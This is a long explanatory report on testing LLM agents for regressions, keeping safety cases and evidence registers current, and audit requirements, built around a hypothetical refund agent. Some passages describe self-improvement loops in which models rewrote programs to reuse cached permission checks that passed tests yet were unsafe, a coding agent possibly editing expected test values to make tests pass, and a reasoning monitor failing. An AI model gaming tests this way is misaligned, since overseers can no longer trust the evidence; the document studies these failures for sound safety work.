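A regression test of ordinary software usually needs one run, because the same input gives the same result. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the shop's agent could refuse a refund in one run and grant it in the next. Chawla and Koul (2026) point out in *Chronicle* that outputs can still differ when developers set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. The agent's tools may also read data that has changed since the last run.

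Suppose the agent gives way to insistent customers in 3 percent of conversations. A test with one conversation would pass 97 percent of the time. If it failed, a developer would probably run it again, see it pass and blame chance. For a system like this, a regression is a change in a rate, so a test has to run enough times to measure that rate.

The shop ran 300 simulated conversations and saw no violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time solves

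(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The shop can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The next table shows the effect of rejecting any version with a violation, for agents with different true rates.

| True violation rate | Chance of at least one violation in 300 runs |
| --- | --- |
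| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 3% | more than 99.9% |

The bound applies only to conversations like the simulated ones, and only if the runs are independent. Running one script 300 times measures only how the agent handles that script. Bhardwaj (2026) adds in *AgentAssay* that some providers reuse stored answers for repeated inputs, which makes an agent look steadier than it is, and that a provider might update the model during a test.

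Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. The number needed for each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the worse rate that the test should detect. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, z₂ is 0.842. To tell 1 percent from 3 percent, the shop would need

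n = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 603

A common variant of the formula gives 605. Detecting a rise from 1 to 5 percent takes about 220 runs per version, but a rise from 1 to 2 percent takes about 1,800. With 300 runs per version, the shop would have roughly an even chance of noticing that the rate had tripled.

The cost depends on the task. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so 605 runs would cost about 3,000 to 9,000 dollars. The much simpler tasks in the AgentAssay experiments cost less than a cent each.

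A new version may be worse than the old one even if a comparison shows no significant difference, because the test may have been too small to detect the decline. Medical researchers address this by testing for non-inferiority, which requires evidence that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a stated tolerance. Under the same requirement, a team that had run too few tests would lack the evidence to approve a risky update.

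### How small losses add up

A tolerance creates another problem when each version is compared only with the one before it. If every version may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can add up to a loss of ten points. An agent that began by overpaying 1 percent of fraudsters could end up overpaying 11 percent, even though every update was approved under the rules.

Losses can also add up even when there is no official tolerance. With 605 runs per version, a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 1.5 percent has only about a one in five chance of triggering the alarm. If the rise is missed, the next version is compared against a baseline of 1.5 percent.

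Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software that keeps receiving updates. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points.

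In one simulation, every proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the measure that fell alternating from one update to the next. Each update looked like an acceptable trade-off, but both measures fell over time. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version. The results for specificity were almost identical.

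| An update must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline (start: 78.8%) | Rises and falls (start: 69.7%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version allowed about nine updates that together lowered the score by seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented most of that loss, but the software could still lose later gains, because a version could get much worse and still beat the original. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems.

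That policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period. If each harmful update has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 percent. The policy therefore sets a single allowance for errors across all tests in a period, and each test uses up part of it. This makes good updates take longer to approve. In a simulation of rapid improvement, average sensitivity over the period was 75.3 percent under this policy and 77.1 percent when updates had to match only the previous version.

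All of these results come from simulations, most of which assumed that the patients did not change. When conditions changed so that the better version could later become the worse one, the strict policy approved updates that looked better only temporarily. Final sensitivity was 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for software that never changed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their strict policies cannot limit errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

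The simplest fixed reference for the refund agent is an absolute limit, such as a violation rate below 1 percent. PRECEPT instead used the agent without a library as its fixed reference. An absolute limit still works after the provider retires the original model, when nobody can rerun the old version on new test conversations.

### Testing one part at a time

Some parts of an agent don't vary. The refund tool is ordinary code, so a developer can test it separately from the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this.

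1. The agent records every model call and tool call in a trace.
2. For some tests, a stand-in with scripted answers replaces the language model, so that the agent reaches the same situation every time.
3. The test checks the trace for the right tool and the right inputs, and ignores the wording of the agent's reply.
4. Tests of single components run first, followed by tests of how components work together and finally tests of the complete agent. A failure at any level stops the process before the more expensive tests begin.

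In one test, a driver asks BMW's prototype assistant to change a phone number. The test passes if the agent calls the update tool with the new number, so the same check works in German or Chinese. The tests covered 96 percent of that agent's code, measured by the lines and branches that ran, but this figure doesn't show how many of the situations customers might create were tested. The only evidence that structural testing saves time or catches more faults is the developers' impressions from their own projects. Kohl and colleagues say a large study comparing development with and without these tests is still needed.

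Scripted answers can be unrealistic because the developer has to guess what a model might do. Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, uses a real incident instead. It records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. To test a fix, the developer chooses which steps to run with the new code, and Chronicle supplies the recorded outputs for the rest. If a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording, the test stops with an error.

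In one of the six incidents in its benchmark, the agent mistook an order number for an amount of money and paid a refund of that size. The test replays the model's recorded refund request, and the current refund tool has to reject it. This check runs in milliseconds without calling a model, so a team can run it after every change.

In all six incidents, the tests failed on the original code and passed on both the corrected code and a harmless edit. But the researchers invented the incidents, fixes and tests together, gave each incident only three steps, and used a simulated model with fixed answers instead of the real one. In a more demanding experiment, they made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 did not affect how the tool handled the recorded input, and 31 altered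 details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the missed changes allowed the recorded harm to happen again.

The 110 missed changes show how little a single recording covers. If the shop replayed last year's 900-dollar fraud, the test would fail if someone had deleted the limit or raised it to 1,000 dollars, but it would still pass if they had raised it to 800.

Replay also can't show whether a new model is easier to persuade, because the recording contains the old model's answers. The developer could run the new model live, but its behaviour would again vary between runs, so one run would not be enough.

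### Testing the complete agent

AgentAssay runs the complete agent repeatedly and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. It calculates a confidence interval for the pass rate, meaning the range of true rates that fit the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. For example, if an agent must succeed 85 percent of the time and succeeds in 90 percent of its test runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. When comparing two versions, AgentAssay reports a regression only if the drop in pass rate is both statistically significant and larger than a threshold the team set in advance.

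AgentAssay can also stop early by using the sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each run, the test updates a score that measures how much better a bad rate explains the results than an acceptable one. If the shop considers 1 percent acceptable and 3 percent bad, the score changes as follows.

violation: + ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01) = + 1.10

clean run: + ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) = − 0.02

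With the same error risks as before, the agent passes when the score falls to −1.56 and fails when it reaches 2.77. It would pass after 77 clean runs in a row, or fail after three violations in the first 28 runs. On average the test would need about 145 runs, compared with about 236 for a fixed-length test of the same question. Both numbers are well below 605 per version because the test compares the agent with a fixed rate, not with another version whose rate is uncertain. But 77 clean runs rule out only rates above about 4 percent, so a shop that wants to show a rate below 1 percent still needs 300 clean runs.

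Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs with five models on three kinds of task. In the main comparison, the sequential test always stopped after 22 runs, 78 percent fewer than the 100 runs of a fixed-size test. However, the agents passed every run, so the result shows only how quickly the method accepts an agent that makes no mistakes.

The same problem affects the headline result, that AgentAssay has an 86 percent chance of detecting changes that pass-or-fail tests never detect. It compares "fingerprints", short lists of numbers that describe each run, including the steps the agent took and the length of its output. Since the pass rate never dropped, the experiment can't show whether a changed fingerprint is an early sign of failure or just a different style. Another version of the method analysed stored runs instead of new ones, but as Bhardwaj acknowledges, stored runs cannot reveal a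 regression in a version of the agent that has not run yet. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

An overall pass rate can also hide a decline in one type of task. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) examined four changes to a coding agent, two to its model and two to its instructions, using 500 programming tasks. One change of model raised the share of solved tasks from 56.4 to 63.4 percent, yet the agent did worse on 13 of the 52 groups of similar tasks. Some of those declines are probably due to chance, because the groups had as few as five tasks and one additional failure counted as a decline.

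CASPER tries to find the declining groups without running every test.

1. It sorts the tests into groups in which the old version behaved similarly and mostly had the same outcome.
2. It runs one to four tests from each group on the new version.
3. It estimates from the results and the agent's logs which groups have probably got worse.
4. It ranks the groups so that developers can test the most suspicious ones first.

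Muse and colleagues measured how early the declining groups appeared in the ranking. With one test per group, CASPER beat a random order by 8 to 34 percent, depending on the change. With four, it beat a random order by 37 to 46 percent, but four tests from each of 52 groups already make up 42 percent of the suite. The figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each change. The study measured whether the agent solved its tasks, not whether it stayed safe, so its results don't justify skipping a safety test that CASPER ranks low.

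Testing groups separately also produces more false alarms. If nothing has changed, testing 20 groups with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each gives a 64 percent chance of at least one. AgentAssay applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many tests, but this makes real declines harder to detect.

### A test suite for the refund limit

The shop could combine these methods and put the cheapest tests first.

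| Test | Language model | Runs | Passes if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds of 200 and 201 dollars on separate orders, and five of 190 dollars on another | Scripted | 1 | The tool pays the 200 dollars and the first 190 and refuses everything else |
| Replay of the 900-dollar laptop fraud | Recorded | 1 | The tool refuses to pay without an employee's approval |
| Comparison of the agent's tools with a list of approved ones | None | 1 | Every tool is on the list |
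| Insistent customers who want more than 200 dollars | Live | 300 | No order exceeds the limit, and the agent never asks a tool to exceed it |
| Honest claims of up to 200 dollars | Live | 100 | The agent handles at least 95 correctly |

The tests with insistent customers need to count the refunds the agent requests as well as those the shop pays. If they counted only payments, they would pass even if a new model ignored the written limit completely, because the check in the refund tool would block every excessive refund. A single excessive payment should block the release, because it means that the code has failed and the safety property is false, whereas a single excessive request means only that the model is imperfect.

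The shop should decide in advance what to do about a single request. It could run another 173 conversations and accept the version if none contains a violation, since one violation in 473 runs is also consistent with a rate below 1 percent. Allowing this extra round would raise the risk of accepting an agent with a true rate of 1 percent from about 5 percent to 7.5 percent.

The 300 conversations should include different approaches, such as a sad story, a legal threat, several small claims and a request for vouchers. Some should be long enough to trigger compaction. But if the shop divides them equally among ten approaches, each gets only 30 runs, and 30 clean runs show only that the failure rate for that approach is below about 10 percent. An agent that gave way to 10 percent of sad stories and to nothing else would have an overall rate of 1 percent, and fraudsters would soon learn to tell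 sad stories. Testing each approach to the 1 percent standard would take 3,000 runs. The shop could keep the basic 300 and add runs for the approaches that a change seems most likely to affect, as CASPER does.

### What the suite would still miss

The suite enforces the limit but does not record the reason for it. If a developer raises the limit to 500 dollars, several tests will fail, and the developer may simply change the expected numbers. People routinely do this after intentional changes, and a coding agent that has to make all the tests pass might do it too. A comment in the test that points to the decision record would at least give the developer a chance to learn about the fraud before changing the numbers.

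**New tools.** A test that checks only the refund tool will miss a payment made in vouchers. The suite above guards against this by adding up everything the customer received for an order, whichever tool provided it, and by failing when the agent has a tool that is not on the list. AgentAssay measures the share of an agent's tools that the tests have used, which can give a similar warning. If the tests use all three of the shop's tools, adding a voucher tool lowers the figure from 100 to 75 percent. But issuing one trivial voucher during a test would bring it back to 100, because the measure ignores how the agent used the tool. Huo and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for when an agent's tests are sufficient.

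**Reused tests.** If developers keep adjusting the instructions until the same 300 conversations pass, the agent may get better at those conversations without becoming safer. Fraudsters also invent new stories, and attacks that worked on an old model can miss a new one's weaknesses, as Mitra found with Gemma 3. Feng and colleagues avoid reusing old data by judging each update only on data collected after its developer proposed it. The shop could write some new conversations for each release and keep others unchanged for comparison. While the old model is still available, the shop should run the new conversations on it too. Otherwise, a higher violation rate could mean that the agent is worse or that the test is harder.

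When two safeguards overlap, the test suite can still pass in full after one of them has gone, so a pass does not show how much redundancy is left. Counting excessive requests to the refund tool shows whether the written rule still works, even though the check in the code would block those requests. That count would not reveal that someone had switched off the fraud filter if the other safeguards stopped every simulated fraudster. To find that out, the shop would have to rerun the conversations with those other safeguards disabled.

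## Keeping safety evidence valid after a change

If the shop's agent passes its 300 test conversations in March and the payment service changes in April, someone has to decide whether the March result is still valid and, if it isn't, what should run until there is a new result.

### A saved permission check

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied both decisions in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), using loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to make it more efficient. The program must have permission for every protected action. A full permission check uses 12 units of resources, while reading the version number of the user's access token (a digital pass) uses only one. In many runs, the model therefore had the program save the result of the full check and reuse it until the version number changed. These more efficient programs passed every test.

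The researchers then made permission depend on delegation. In the shop, suppose Maria may approve large refunds because a manager has delegated that right to her. If the manager loses the right, Maria loses it too, but her own record doesn't change. A program that checks her permission every time stops paying the refunds she approves, while a program that relies on a saved answer keeps paying them.

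The main experiment used 48 histories, each a long sequence of edits by GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5. An archive stored the versions with their test scores. The new kind of permission was introduced after eight edits. Each history continued in two copies from the twentieth edit. One copy kept ranking versions by their old scores, and the other first retested the archive and updated the scores. The table shows the versions each copy chose after 60 edits.

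| Result, of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe on the original tests, extended to cover the change | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on those tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

For each of the 22 unsafe choices, the archive also contained a correct version. In one history, relying on the old scores kept the version from the third edit in use until the hundredth, although the versions from the ninth and thirteenth edits were correct.

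The independent tests combined events in ways that the original tests did not. One program that failed the independent tests saved a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all the answers. Checking request A updated that number, which made the outdated answer for request B look current.

The testbed is artificial and gives retesting an advantage, because the researchers supplied the new permission rule and its tests together. The shop would have to notice that delegated approval needs a new test, since rerunning the 300 conversations from March would not reveal the problem.

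The effect also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues optimised agents for customer-service conversations about flights and shopping. Six rounds of optimisation did not make the agents more likely to act after a customer had withdrawn permission. They proposed such actions in 63 of 672 cases before optimisation and 57 of 672 afterwards.

### When every version fails

A program can stay in use even after retesting shows that it is unsafe. In each round of these loops, the candidates were the current program and two rewrites. A common rule keeps the current program if no candidate passes, which makes sense only if the current program still works.

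Zhang and colleagues compared this rule, which keeps the current program, with one that restores the original, correct program, using the same failed programs and rewrites for both. In the 14 cases where the current program and both rewrites failed, keeping the current program always left an unsafe program running, while restoring the original always ended the problem. In a longer experiment, the tests eventually rejected every unsafe program, but the loops still ran unsafe programs in 346 later rounds because the rewrites had also failed. Qwen3 Coder had written the edits in 345 of those rounds. A better editor makes such failures rarer, but the loop still needs a rule for handling them.

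One such rule is validated rollback, which restores an earlier version only if it passes the current tests. In a related experiment with 72 histories, the latest version that had passed the old tests was unsafe under the new permissions in 20 histories and wrong in some other way in 15. When OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o, the new model had caused the problem, so rolling back was reasonable. Rolling back is riskier when the system's surroundings have changed, because the old version may never have run under the new conditions.

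Sometimes no version passes. The researchers created this situation in 24 histories by adding a requirement that invalidated every stored program, including the original. Pausing the system prevented unauthorised actions until the model produced a repair. The repair took one round in 23 histories and two rounds in the other one.

The shop could face the same situation if its provider retired the old model and the new one failed the 300 conversations. It could then switch off the refund tool and send refund requests to employees while keeping the rest of the agent running.

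*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes automatically restricting an agent's permissions when the evidence behind them lapses and allowing them to be restored when new evidence arrives. During a severe disruption, a trading agent tested in calm markets might have to ask for approval or only give recommendations. The system also rechecks queued actions, so that a trade authorised under earlier conditions does not go through after they change.

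### A register of test results

To restrict or retest an agent at the right time, the shop needs to know what each test result depends on. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register for this. Each entry links a claim to its evidence and lists the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and other parts used in the test. It also records the test conditions, an owner, a review date, an optional expiry date and the changes that would void the result.

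An entry for the refund limit might record that no order received more than 200 dollars in refunds without approval in 300 simulated conversations on 12 March. It would list the model and the versions of the instructions and payment tools, and note that every conversation was in English. The shop would review the result on 12 June, and the result would expire on 12 September even if nothing appeared to have changed.

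When a part changes, the response depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence depends on that part. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

| Size of the change | To a critical part | To a relevant part | To a peripheral part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"No effect" means the shop only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the agent may continue until a deadline, but the shop can't use the old result to give the agent more authority. "Invalid" means the result no longer supports the claim, which then counts as unresolved. If the agent's authorisation relied on that result, the people responsible must decide whether it may keep running.

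Suppose the shop has three kinds of evidence. A code test checks the refund tool alone, the 300 conversations test the complete agent, and planted false claims test whether employees read what they approve. For the conversations, the model and the set of payment tools are critical, and the instructions are relevant. For the planted claims, the payment tools are relevant and the model is peripheral, because it only writes the summaries that employees read.

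| Evidence | Greeting reworded (patch) | Voucher tool added (major) | Model replaced (major) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code test of the refund tool | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 300 conversations | No effect | Invalid | Invalid |
| Planted false claims | No effect | Retest | Review |

The code test remains valid after all three changes, but after the second it shows only that the refund tool rejects excessive refunds. The agent may still pay too much in vouchers.

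Careful people could fill in the register differently. In Srivastava's example, also an invented refund agent, a major change of model voids the evidence for a server check that is supposed to reject excessive refunds whatever the model requests. That seems overcautious if the check really doesn't depend on the model, but a new model might try a sequence of requests that the old tests never included, such as five refunds of $190.

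### Safety cases that change with the system

Developers can use a register to see which results have lapsed and a safety case to see why those results mattered. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its safety case, the shop might argue that fraud losses stay small because the refund tool enforces the limit, the model rarely attempts a refund above it, and employees examine larger refund claims. The shop would cite separate evidence for each of these reasons.

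The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety engineers maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired. Safety cases for the most capable AI models, by contrast, mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a case merely confirms a decision already made.

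A safety case is hard to update because its parts depend on one another. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which a single change may require many others, and people struggle to find them all in poorly structured documents. Change impact analysis follows these dependencies from the changed part to the evidence and then to the claims. If the shop replaces its approval screen, for example, the analysis should lead to the planted-claims test and then to the claim that employees examine large refunds.

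Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed connecting the case to the running system, using an example from aviation. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a set of slides on that paper, lists four continuing activities:

1. **Identify** the assumptions whose failure would weaken the case. The shop assumes that employees read claims before approving them.
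2. **Monitor** them. The shop records how long each approval takes and how many planted false claims get through.
3. **Analyse** what a change means. If the typical approval falls from two minutes to four seconds, the case for employee review has weakened, even if no fraud has occurred.
4. **Respond** by changing the system, the case or both. The shop might give employees fewer claims to review, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

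This departs from the older view that engineers should establish enough confidence before a system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises that view as holding that having to update the argument once the system is in service suggests it was invalid from the beginning. That is a harsh judgement on an assurance case for a rented model, since a sound argument can fail a month later because the provider has changed something.

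UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, makes monitoring more specific by using safety performance indicators. Each indicator measures something tied to one claim and has a threshold. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that the claim no longer holds if the indicator crosses its threshold. The shop could use the following indicators.

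| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No customer gets more than 200 dollars on an order without approval | Total of refunds, credit and vouchers per order | Any unapproved total above 200 dollars |
| The model rarely tries to exceed the limit | Share of conversations with an excessive request to a tool | 1 percent |
| Employees examine claims before approving them | Share of planted false claims approved | 5 percent |
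| Most honest claims stay below 200 dollars | Share of honest claims above that amount | 5 percent |

Good readings support a claim less strongly than a bad one counts against it. A month without excessive payments, for example, might mean only that no fraudster tried. If a case has no numerical confidence levels, people can consider sustained good performance in periodic reviews. With numerical levels, each reading can raise or lower confidence, and *A Subjective Logic-based method* proposes a rule for this.

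An indicator can also fail by itself. A monitor of the model's reasoning, for example, would have failed after Google's accidental penalty. The shop's indicators avoid this particular problem because they measure payments and tool requests instead of what the model writes about them.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) notes that earlier research on continuously updated safety cases had not settled how to define monitors, link violations to the case, or respond to them. Zhang and colleagues found the response very important, because an alarm does no good if the failed version keeps running.

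### Proposals for AI agents

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the owner of an AI product may rent a model that its supplier can update without notice. The owner then can't freeze the system it has tested, a problem aircraft makers rarely face. The paper proposes a builder that imports new test results into the safety case, a validator that independent reviewers use to check the case, and a registry that stores approved versions.

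*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, proposes a shorter document for each deployed agent. This profile states how independently the agent may act, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. It has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it or require partial retesting. Removing a critical control or adding a type of action with more serious consequences would normally void the profile.

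If a bank builds a thousand agents on one platform, a fault in the platform can affect all of them. Hsu and colleagues therefore give the platform its own profile, and if that profile becomes void, so do the profiles of the agents that rely on the platform. They also classify an agent by how people use it. If employees approve its actions without reading them, they classify the agent as more independent than it was set up to be.

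These proposals need trustworthy evidence, and agents increasingly produce the evidence too. Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, points out that code, tests and specifications may all repeat the same mistake if the same family of models wrote them. For example, a coding agent that wrongly assumes the 200-dollar limit covers only refunds could write a voucher tool without a limit and then a test that accepts it, and the register would show a new, passing result for every part.

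### Requalifying tools in aviation

Aviation has stricter rules about when old evidence still counts. DO-330 covers the software tools engineers use to develop and check aircraft software. If a tool misses an error, the error may reach an aircraft, so the tool must be qualified before its results count. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises what happens when engineers want to reuse a qualified tool.

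| What has changed | What the applicant must do |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, including the tool's version and surroundings | Nothing further |
| Only the surroundings in which the tool runs | Show that the new surroundings are equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool itself | Requalify it, using an impact analysis to decide which earlier evidence remains valid |

In aviation, if the surroundings change, the qualification lapses unless the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent to the old ones. R-BED instead treats evidence as still valid after a change to any part that the entry does not list. Under a rule like aviation's, the shop would have to show that the voucher tool made no difference to the refund limit. It could not show this, and would discover the problem by trying.

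Aviation also judges a change by whether it affects the connection between the tool's output and the safety objective, rather than by its size. R-BED's labels could mislead here because someone has to decide whether a new sentence is a patch or a major change, and the short-answer instruction that Anthropic had to withdraw from Claude Code might well have counted as a patch.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to trace every piece of the most critical code to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a defect even if it works. A developer tidying such code can therefore find out what each line is for, although the requirement may not describe the accident or fraud that prompted it.

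A language model can't meet this standard, because no one can trace a weight to a requirement. Zietsman quotes European aviation guidance that describes the link in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic", and therefore proposes applying the aviation rules to the instruction file, which is fixed text and can state when it needs to be checked again. That would have helped with outdated instructions, but a complete and current file does not show that the model follows it.

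### Dependencies that nobody listed

The weakest point of any register is that people have to fill it in. If the entry for the 300 conversations named only the refund tool instead of the whole set of payment tools, the entry would still be marked as valid after vouchers were added. Srivastava partly guards against this by requiring a retest after any non-trivial change if an entry lists no dependencies, but that rule doesn't cover an entry whose list is incomplete.

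*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes how little a company may know about its agents. An employee in the legal department of a large aerospace company, who was not an engineer, had built an agent that came to handle sensitive work. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and whom it would alert, nobody could answer.

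Levy and Berger propose mapping everything such an agent relies on, including documents, schedules and access rights. They also propose a short list of conditions for software to check regularly, such as whether the agent still has an owner.

Software can fill in part of the map. The shop could log the complete text that reaches the model and the full list of tools, and flag any difference from the tested version. This check would probably have exposed Grok's old instructions, but it would not detect a change inside a rented model or a rise in honest claims above 200 dollars.

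An expiry date helps with dependencies that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't require anyone to notice a change. Hsu and colleagues mention a version that revokes every profile after a set number of days unless someone confirms it with fresh evidence. The old tests can still miss a new problem, so the shop should look for new tools and new kinds of fraud at each renewal.

### Why a model is hard to isolate

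Engineers often divide a system into modules to limit how much a change in one part affects the rest. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines modular safety cases with dynamic ones, so that people can re-examine one module when the system changes. This works well if a module's effects on the others pass through a few known connections.

A language model has no separate module for refusing excessive refunds, so a change made for another purpose can affect those refusals. For example, fine-tuning one model on harmless maths problems weakened its refusals of harmful requests. A register can record that the model changed, but not which behaviours stayed the same. When the model changes, the shop must therefore retest every claim that depends on the model's behaviour.

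Researchers have also found pairs of updates that are safe separately but unsafe together, so a company that uses a register to assess each change alone may approve both. Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED does not track the accumulation of many small changes and advises companies to set a limit on it. For example, the shop could rerun all the conversations after ten edits to the instructions, even if each edit counted as a patch.

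The refund tool is easier to isolate. When more of the safety case rests on ordinary code like this, the shop has less to retest after its provider releases a new model. This helps less with properties that code can't easily check, such as whether the agent misleads customers.

### The cost of testing again

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run costs 5 to 15 dollars, so rerunning the 300 conversations every week for a year would cost at least 78,000 dollars, possibly more than the fraud the reruns prevent. Frequent tests also raise false alarms. An agent with a true violation rate of only 0.1 percent would show at least one violation in about 13 of the 52 reruns.

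Keeping a safety case up to date also takes people's time. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that writing and maintaining safety cases by hand can take several months and that reviewing them remains mostly manual. The study used language models for some of the reviewing but recommends keeping a person involved. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases assume people manage each change, whereas agents can change code, prompts and tools faster than anyone can update the safety argument.

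Retesting was manageable in the permission experiments, where checking each version under current conditions before running it increased the number of tests by 23.1 percent. In a separate comparison, full testing from the start kept all 288 final programs correct and still cut their running costs by about 43 percent. Partial testing in the early rounds cut running costs by about 61 percent, but only 193 of the 288 programs were correct.

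These savings exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the optimisation saved. With validated rollback and 100 batches per version, the total cost, including tests, was about 65 percent of the original program's. The shop can therefore spread the cost of testing over more batches by releasing changes less often and testing several at once, though it will then take longer to find which change caused a failure.

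*ESCROW* (2026) uses periodic maintenance of this kind. A language model revises an agent's skills, and a separate step uses test results to determine whether to deploy the revised skills. New cases from daily operation are added to the tests before each round, so the test set is updated as customers' behaviour changes.

The frequency of checks can also depend on the possible harm. Srivastava suggests, as an illustration, monthly tests of the controls and a new authorisation every 90 days for the most dangerous risks, and yearly tests for the least dangerous. Levy and Berger recommend lighter checks for informal agents than for those doing legal or financial work. The shop could run its quick code tests after every change and run the test conversations only after changes that affect the model, the payment tools or the refund instructions.

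### What companies have used in practice

The older methods have a long record, and the versions for AI agents have almost none.

| Method | How far anyone has tried it |
| --- | --- |
| Aviation requalification | American and European regulators enforce it |
| Conventional safety cases | Nuclear, aviation and other industries have used them for decades |
| Dynamic safety cases | Research examples, with few practical applications |
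| R-BED's register | One invented refund agent |
| Agent Reliability Profiles | A draft for comment |
| Levy and Berger's regular checks | A prototype and six scenarios that the researchers wrote |
| Shajari's shrinking permissions | Simulated trading |
| Refreshed scores and validated rollback | Constructed permission tasks |

*Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, 2015) applied change impact analysis to a real safety-critical system from industry. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) found that practical applications of dynamic safety cases were still scarce ten years after the original proposal, and used collaborative robots as an example. Among the AI proposals, Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a real government system for evaluating tenders. Britto describes the Ericsson architecture as a hypothesis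 that nobody has implemented.

Anthropic has promised to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, so it doesn't have to decide which results an edit affects, but only a company that can afford that many tests can do the same. For everyone else, the useful experiment would be to keep a register of which results each change affects for a deployed agent over a year of ordinary changes, while also rerunning the full test suite after each one. Comparing the register with the full test results would show how many failures would have been missed by relying on the register and how many tests could safely have been skipped.

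## What audits and regulation require when a system changes

So far, the shop has decided for itself when its evidence is out of date. An outside auditor or a regulator could decide instead, but both have traditionally inspected a product before release and then relied on it staying the same.

### What a one-time audit establishes

Suppose an auditor tests the refund agent on 12 March and finds that it pays no customer more than 200 dollars per order without approval. The finding covers one configuration, tested in particular ways on one date. It lapses when the shop changes that configuration, and it can lapse even if nobody changes the agent.

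*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. One program scores each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients afterwards, with looser alarm thresholds for those rated low-risk. The first program's maker then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The monitoring program may now miss patients who are getting worse, because its maker tested it with the old scores.

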